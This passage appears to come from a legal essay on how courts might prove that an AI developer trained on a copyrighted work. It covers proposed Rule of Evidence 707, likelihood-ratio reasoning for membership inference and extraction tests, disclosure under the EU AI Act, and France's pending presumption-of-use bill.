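Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a printout that a party offers without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover such printouts. The first version, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), would have admitted this kind of "machine-generated evidence" only if it met the same requirements as expert testimony. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish that version, with the Department of Justice voting against, and took comments from August 2025 to February 2026.

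Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and a few saw no problem to solve yet. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. The committee chose not to publish this version and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away.

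The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). LCJ, a group that represents the defence side in civil cases, describes the purpose of an October symposium as deciding whether the rule is needed at all (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

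If the rule ever took effect, it would matter more for membership inference than for extraction. A membership score is a program's prediction, so the rule would probably cover one offered without an expert. The committee's example is a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity, which a copyright claimant might well use on a model's outputs. A transcript that reproduces a newspaper article is harder to classify, because claimants offer it as something like a copy found in the defendant's possession, not as an opinion.

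Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to treat AI statements as hearsay (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, so under this proposal a novelist could not simply tell the jury that a chatbot had confirmed it was trained on the novel. That would be sensible, because a chatbot can confirm training on a book that does not exist. The novelist could still show that the chatbot had reproduced chapter one, because the hearsay rule covers only statements that a party offers as true.

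### From error rates to degrees of proof

A court wants to know how likely it is that the developer used the text, given a positive test. The error rates do not answer that alone. They give the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the positive result is if the developer used the text than if it did not:

likelihood ratio = true positive rate / false positive rate

A test that detects 1 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members has a ratio of 10. To apply it, the court needs a starting probability based on the other evidence, called the prior, and converts it to odds:

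odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the other evidence puts the probability that a developer trained on Mia Müller's letter at 50 per cent. A positive result multiplies the odds by 10, from 1:1 to 10:1, which raises the probability to about 91 per cent. If the other evidence puts the probability at only 1 per cent, the same result raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, and the probability to about 9 per cent.

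The last two columns of the table show how strong a test must be to reach two levels of certainty. The 95 per cent level is only an illustration of a strict standard such as Germany's.

| Probability before the test | After a positive test with a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to pass 50% | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | more than 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 53% | more than 9 | 171 |
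| 1% | 9% | more than 99 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 1% | more than 999 | 18,981 |

A negative result from the same test is almost no evidence of non-membership, so a developer cannot use it as a defence. The test comes back negative for 99 per cent of members and 99.9 per cent of non-members, which means a negative result lowers a prior of 50 per cent only to about 49.8 per cent.

Combining tests helps much only if they are independent. Two independent positives with a combined likelihood ratio of 100 would raise a prior of 1 per cent to just over 50 per cent, barely enough to meet the civil standard of proof in England. But two attacks that both rely on the model's loss will tend to be wrong about the same predictable letter, so the second adds little.

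For long extracted passages, human error limits the likelihood ratio more than chance does. If coincidence were the only other explanation, a match of fifty tokens would give an enormous ratio. But if there is one chance in 500 that the tester left web search on and the text came from there, the ratio cannot exceed 500. A ratio of 500 would raise a prior probability of 1 per cent to about 83 per cent, which meets the civil standard of proof in England but perhaps not in Germany. Forensic laboratories face the same limit with DNA, because a mix-up of samples is far more likely than two strangers sharing a full profile.

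Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and English courts have discouraged some of it. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), a case about the cause of a fire, the Court of Appeal objected to treating the proof of past events as a matter of percentages. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, it criticised a likelihood ratio for a shoe mark because there were no certain figures on how common the shoe was. That criticism applies well to membership inference on commercial models. The ratio of 10 assumes a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate for Müller's letter is 1 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the test is worthless. The arithmetic is still useful for checking whether a claim of near-certainty is plausible.

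### Searching thousands of records

A low prior is realistic when someone tests a large archive without a particular reason to suspect each item. Suppose a publisher runs the same test on 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. The test should correctly flag one of the 100. It should also flag about ten of the other 9,900, so about ten of the publisher's eleven hits would be wrong.

If the publisher's report contains only the eleven hits, each looks convincing because the test's false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that each accusation is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, when the likelihood is about 9 per cent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

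The number of hits has to be judged against the total number of tests. A developer that had used none of the 10,000 articles should expect about ten hits, and would get eleven or more roughly four times in ten. A developer that had used all of them should expect about 100. Eleven hits are therefore about what we would expect if the developer had used none of the articles, while 100 would be strong evidence, across the archive as a whole, that it had used them, provided the false positive rate is right.

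Leaving out failed attempts weakens extraction evidence less, because long matches do not arise by chance. But a court that sees only the successful attempts cannot tell how often an ordinary user would obtain the text, or how much of the archive the model has memorised.

### What a sound extraction report would record

No single official standard covers extraction tests in court. The most useful official list is the draft note to Rule 707 in Furman's report, which tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. Researchers have added requirements of their own. Zhang and colleagues' limit on the false positive rate depends on the number of prompts tried, and Cooper and colleagues set their thresholds with newer books by the same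 authors. Together these suggest that a report should record the following:

- **The exact model.** The report needs the version, the date, the settings and whether the tester used the website or the developer interface. Companies can change what runs behind a product name, and Ahmed and colleagues got different results through different routes.
- **Proof that search was off.** The report should include the chatbot's response to a request for a newly published article.
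- **Every prompt tried.** This includes failures, earlier trials and the number of attempts at each prompt.
- **Prompts fixed in advance.** The tester can deposit them with a notary or send them to the other side before the first query. For a book, a simple rule such as "the first 50 tokens of every tenth page" leaves no room to pick favourites.
- **Comparison texts.** These should be similar works that were certainly outside the training data, under the same procedure.
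- **Repeat runs.** The tester should choose their number beforehand. If 12 of 200 runs produce a passage, the rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 10 per cent. GEMA's one published hit in 176 prompts could not give a figure nearly as precise.
- **A measure of similarity.** The parties should agree on it before they see the results, including how long a match must be, which differences they will ignore and how they will treat quotations from other works.

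If a tester tries 40 unseen books as comparison texts and extracts none, the test's true false positive rate could still be about 7 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the tester would need about 3,000 comparison texts without a single match. Extraction of long passages doesn't need that many because a coincidental match is so improbable, and 40 books are enough to catch gross errors such as a search tool left on. Membership inference can't rely on that improbability, so it depends on the comparison texts alone.

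### Who can follow such a protocol

A developer can follow every step because it has the weights, the old versions and the training data. It can choose comparison texts that it knows it did not train on, and it can run the test on the model without filters. Outside experts can do most of this for open-weight models such as Llama, although they usually have to rely on publication dates to find texts that were not in the training data.

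Outsiders who test a commercial model depend on the company for access. The company can withdraw the model before trial, block the prompts or hide the token probabilities. Its terms of use may also forbid the test, an objection that OpenAI raised against the New York Times. The draft note to Rule 707 mentions research licences as one way to give opponents and independent evaluators real access.

Private individuals are the least able to meet these requirements. Müller has the text of her letter and can type in its first sentence, but she cannot choose a fair comparison set of letters that were not in the training data, or establish which version of the model she was using. She would need a court to appoint an expert with access to the model. An expert who also had the training data could search it for the letter, but finding it would prove only that the letter was used in training, not that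 the weights contain it.

### Disclosure instead of forensic proof

The developer knows what it trained on, so the most direct way to prove that it used a work in training is to make it tell the court. In US litigation, each side has broad rights to demand relevant documents from the other. The judge in the Anthropic case relied on such documents. English courts also order disclosure.

German courts order less disclosure, but section 101a of the German Copyright Act lets a rightholder demand documents or an inspection if infringement is sufficiently likely. This standard is lower than the standard of proof in section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, so a test that is too weak to prove a case might still be enough to get access to the developer's records.

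The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure without a lawsuit. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on their training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, describes these duties in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). They have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

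The summaries describe sources and do not list individual works. Under the template, developers name the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content. A local newspaper's site may be too small to appear, so its absence would prove little. If it does appear, Müller's letter is much more likely to have been in the data, although the developer may not have collected every page. Such a listing could raise the prior from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the same positive test would then put the probability that the letter was in the data at 91 per cent instead of 9.

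Supporters of the summaries value them because they cost rightholders nothing and do not reveal a company's full recipe. The sponsors of a French bill think the summaries reveal too little for rightholders to enforce their rights in court, and propose changing the rules of proof.

### The French presumption of use

The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a bill that Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced in December 2025, would apply to civil disputes, including those already in progress. A court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if a single clue made that use plausible. The clue could concern the system's development, deployment or output, and the provider could rebut the presumption.

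According to the Conseil d'État, the clue could be the chatbot's answer, a technical expert's report, a scientific article or facts revealed in a foreign lawsuit. The presumption would cover only use, not whether a model stores a work or whether anyone can retrieve it. The judge would still have to decide whether the use was a reproduction, whether the developer had lawful access to the work and whether the text and data mining exception applied.

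#### The case for it

The Sénat's explanation of the bill says that it would correct the imbalance of information between rightholders and AI companies and encourage them to negotiate licences, after their talks failed. The law journal editorial *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026) argues that secrecy about training data neutralises the right to a legal remedy. The Conseil d'État found no conflict between the bill and the French constitution or EU law, because member states may set the rules of proof in their own courts.

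#### The case against it

*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article in Journal du Net, objects that the bill would require an impossible proof of a negative, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Industry representatives also warned that some models might leave France, but Boero (2026) points out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they gave no example.

A developer that kept its training data can search it for the work, so the objection about proving a negative is overstated in that case. The search may miss altered copies, as experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest, but the Conseil d'État expects a defendant to produce only the evidence it has. A judge could also appoint an expert who protects trade secrets.

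The objection has more force for a small French company that builds a product on somebody else's model. The presumption would apply to that company too, although it has never seen the training data. The Conseil d'État answers that the company could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability. That may not help much if the developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate.

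Much also depends on how strong a clue judges require. A long passage from the work in the chatbot's output is strong evidence. A correct plot summary of a famous novel is weak evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews. If judges accepted any positive membership inference test, the publisher with 10,000 articles would get eleven presumptions, about ten of them wrong, and a developer without records could not rebut them. Judges could prevent this by asking how many works the claimant tested.

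#### Where the bill stands

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. The Assemblée nationale's committee left the article unchanged (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026), but deputies ran out of time to debate the bill in June. On 18 November the committee approved a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day the far-right National Rally proposed a series of changes that slowed the bill (Burnod, *PPL Darcos*, 2026). Time ran out again without a vote (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026), so the bill is still pending.

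### The European Parliament's proposal

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. It called for developers to itemise the protected works they use, which would go well beyond the summaries the AI Act requires. It also called for a presumption of use against developers that do not meet their transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose legislation to implement it.

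The Parliament's version would depend on the developer's failure to disclose, while the French version would depend on a clue that the claimant finds. Rightholders could invoke the Parliament's presumption without a forensic test, and a developer could avoid it by publishing a complete list. But that list would be hard to compile, because a dataset scraped from the web can contain billions of pages, nearly all of them automatically protected by copyright, and no register exists for matching each page to its owner. A list of web addresses would be more practical, and would be enough for Müller to look up the page with her letter.
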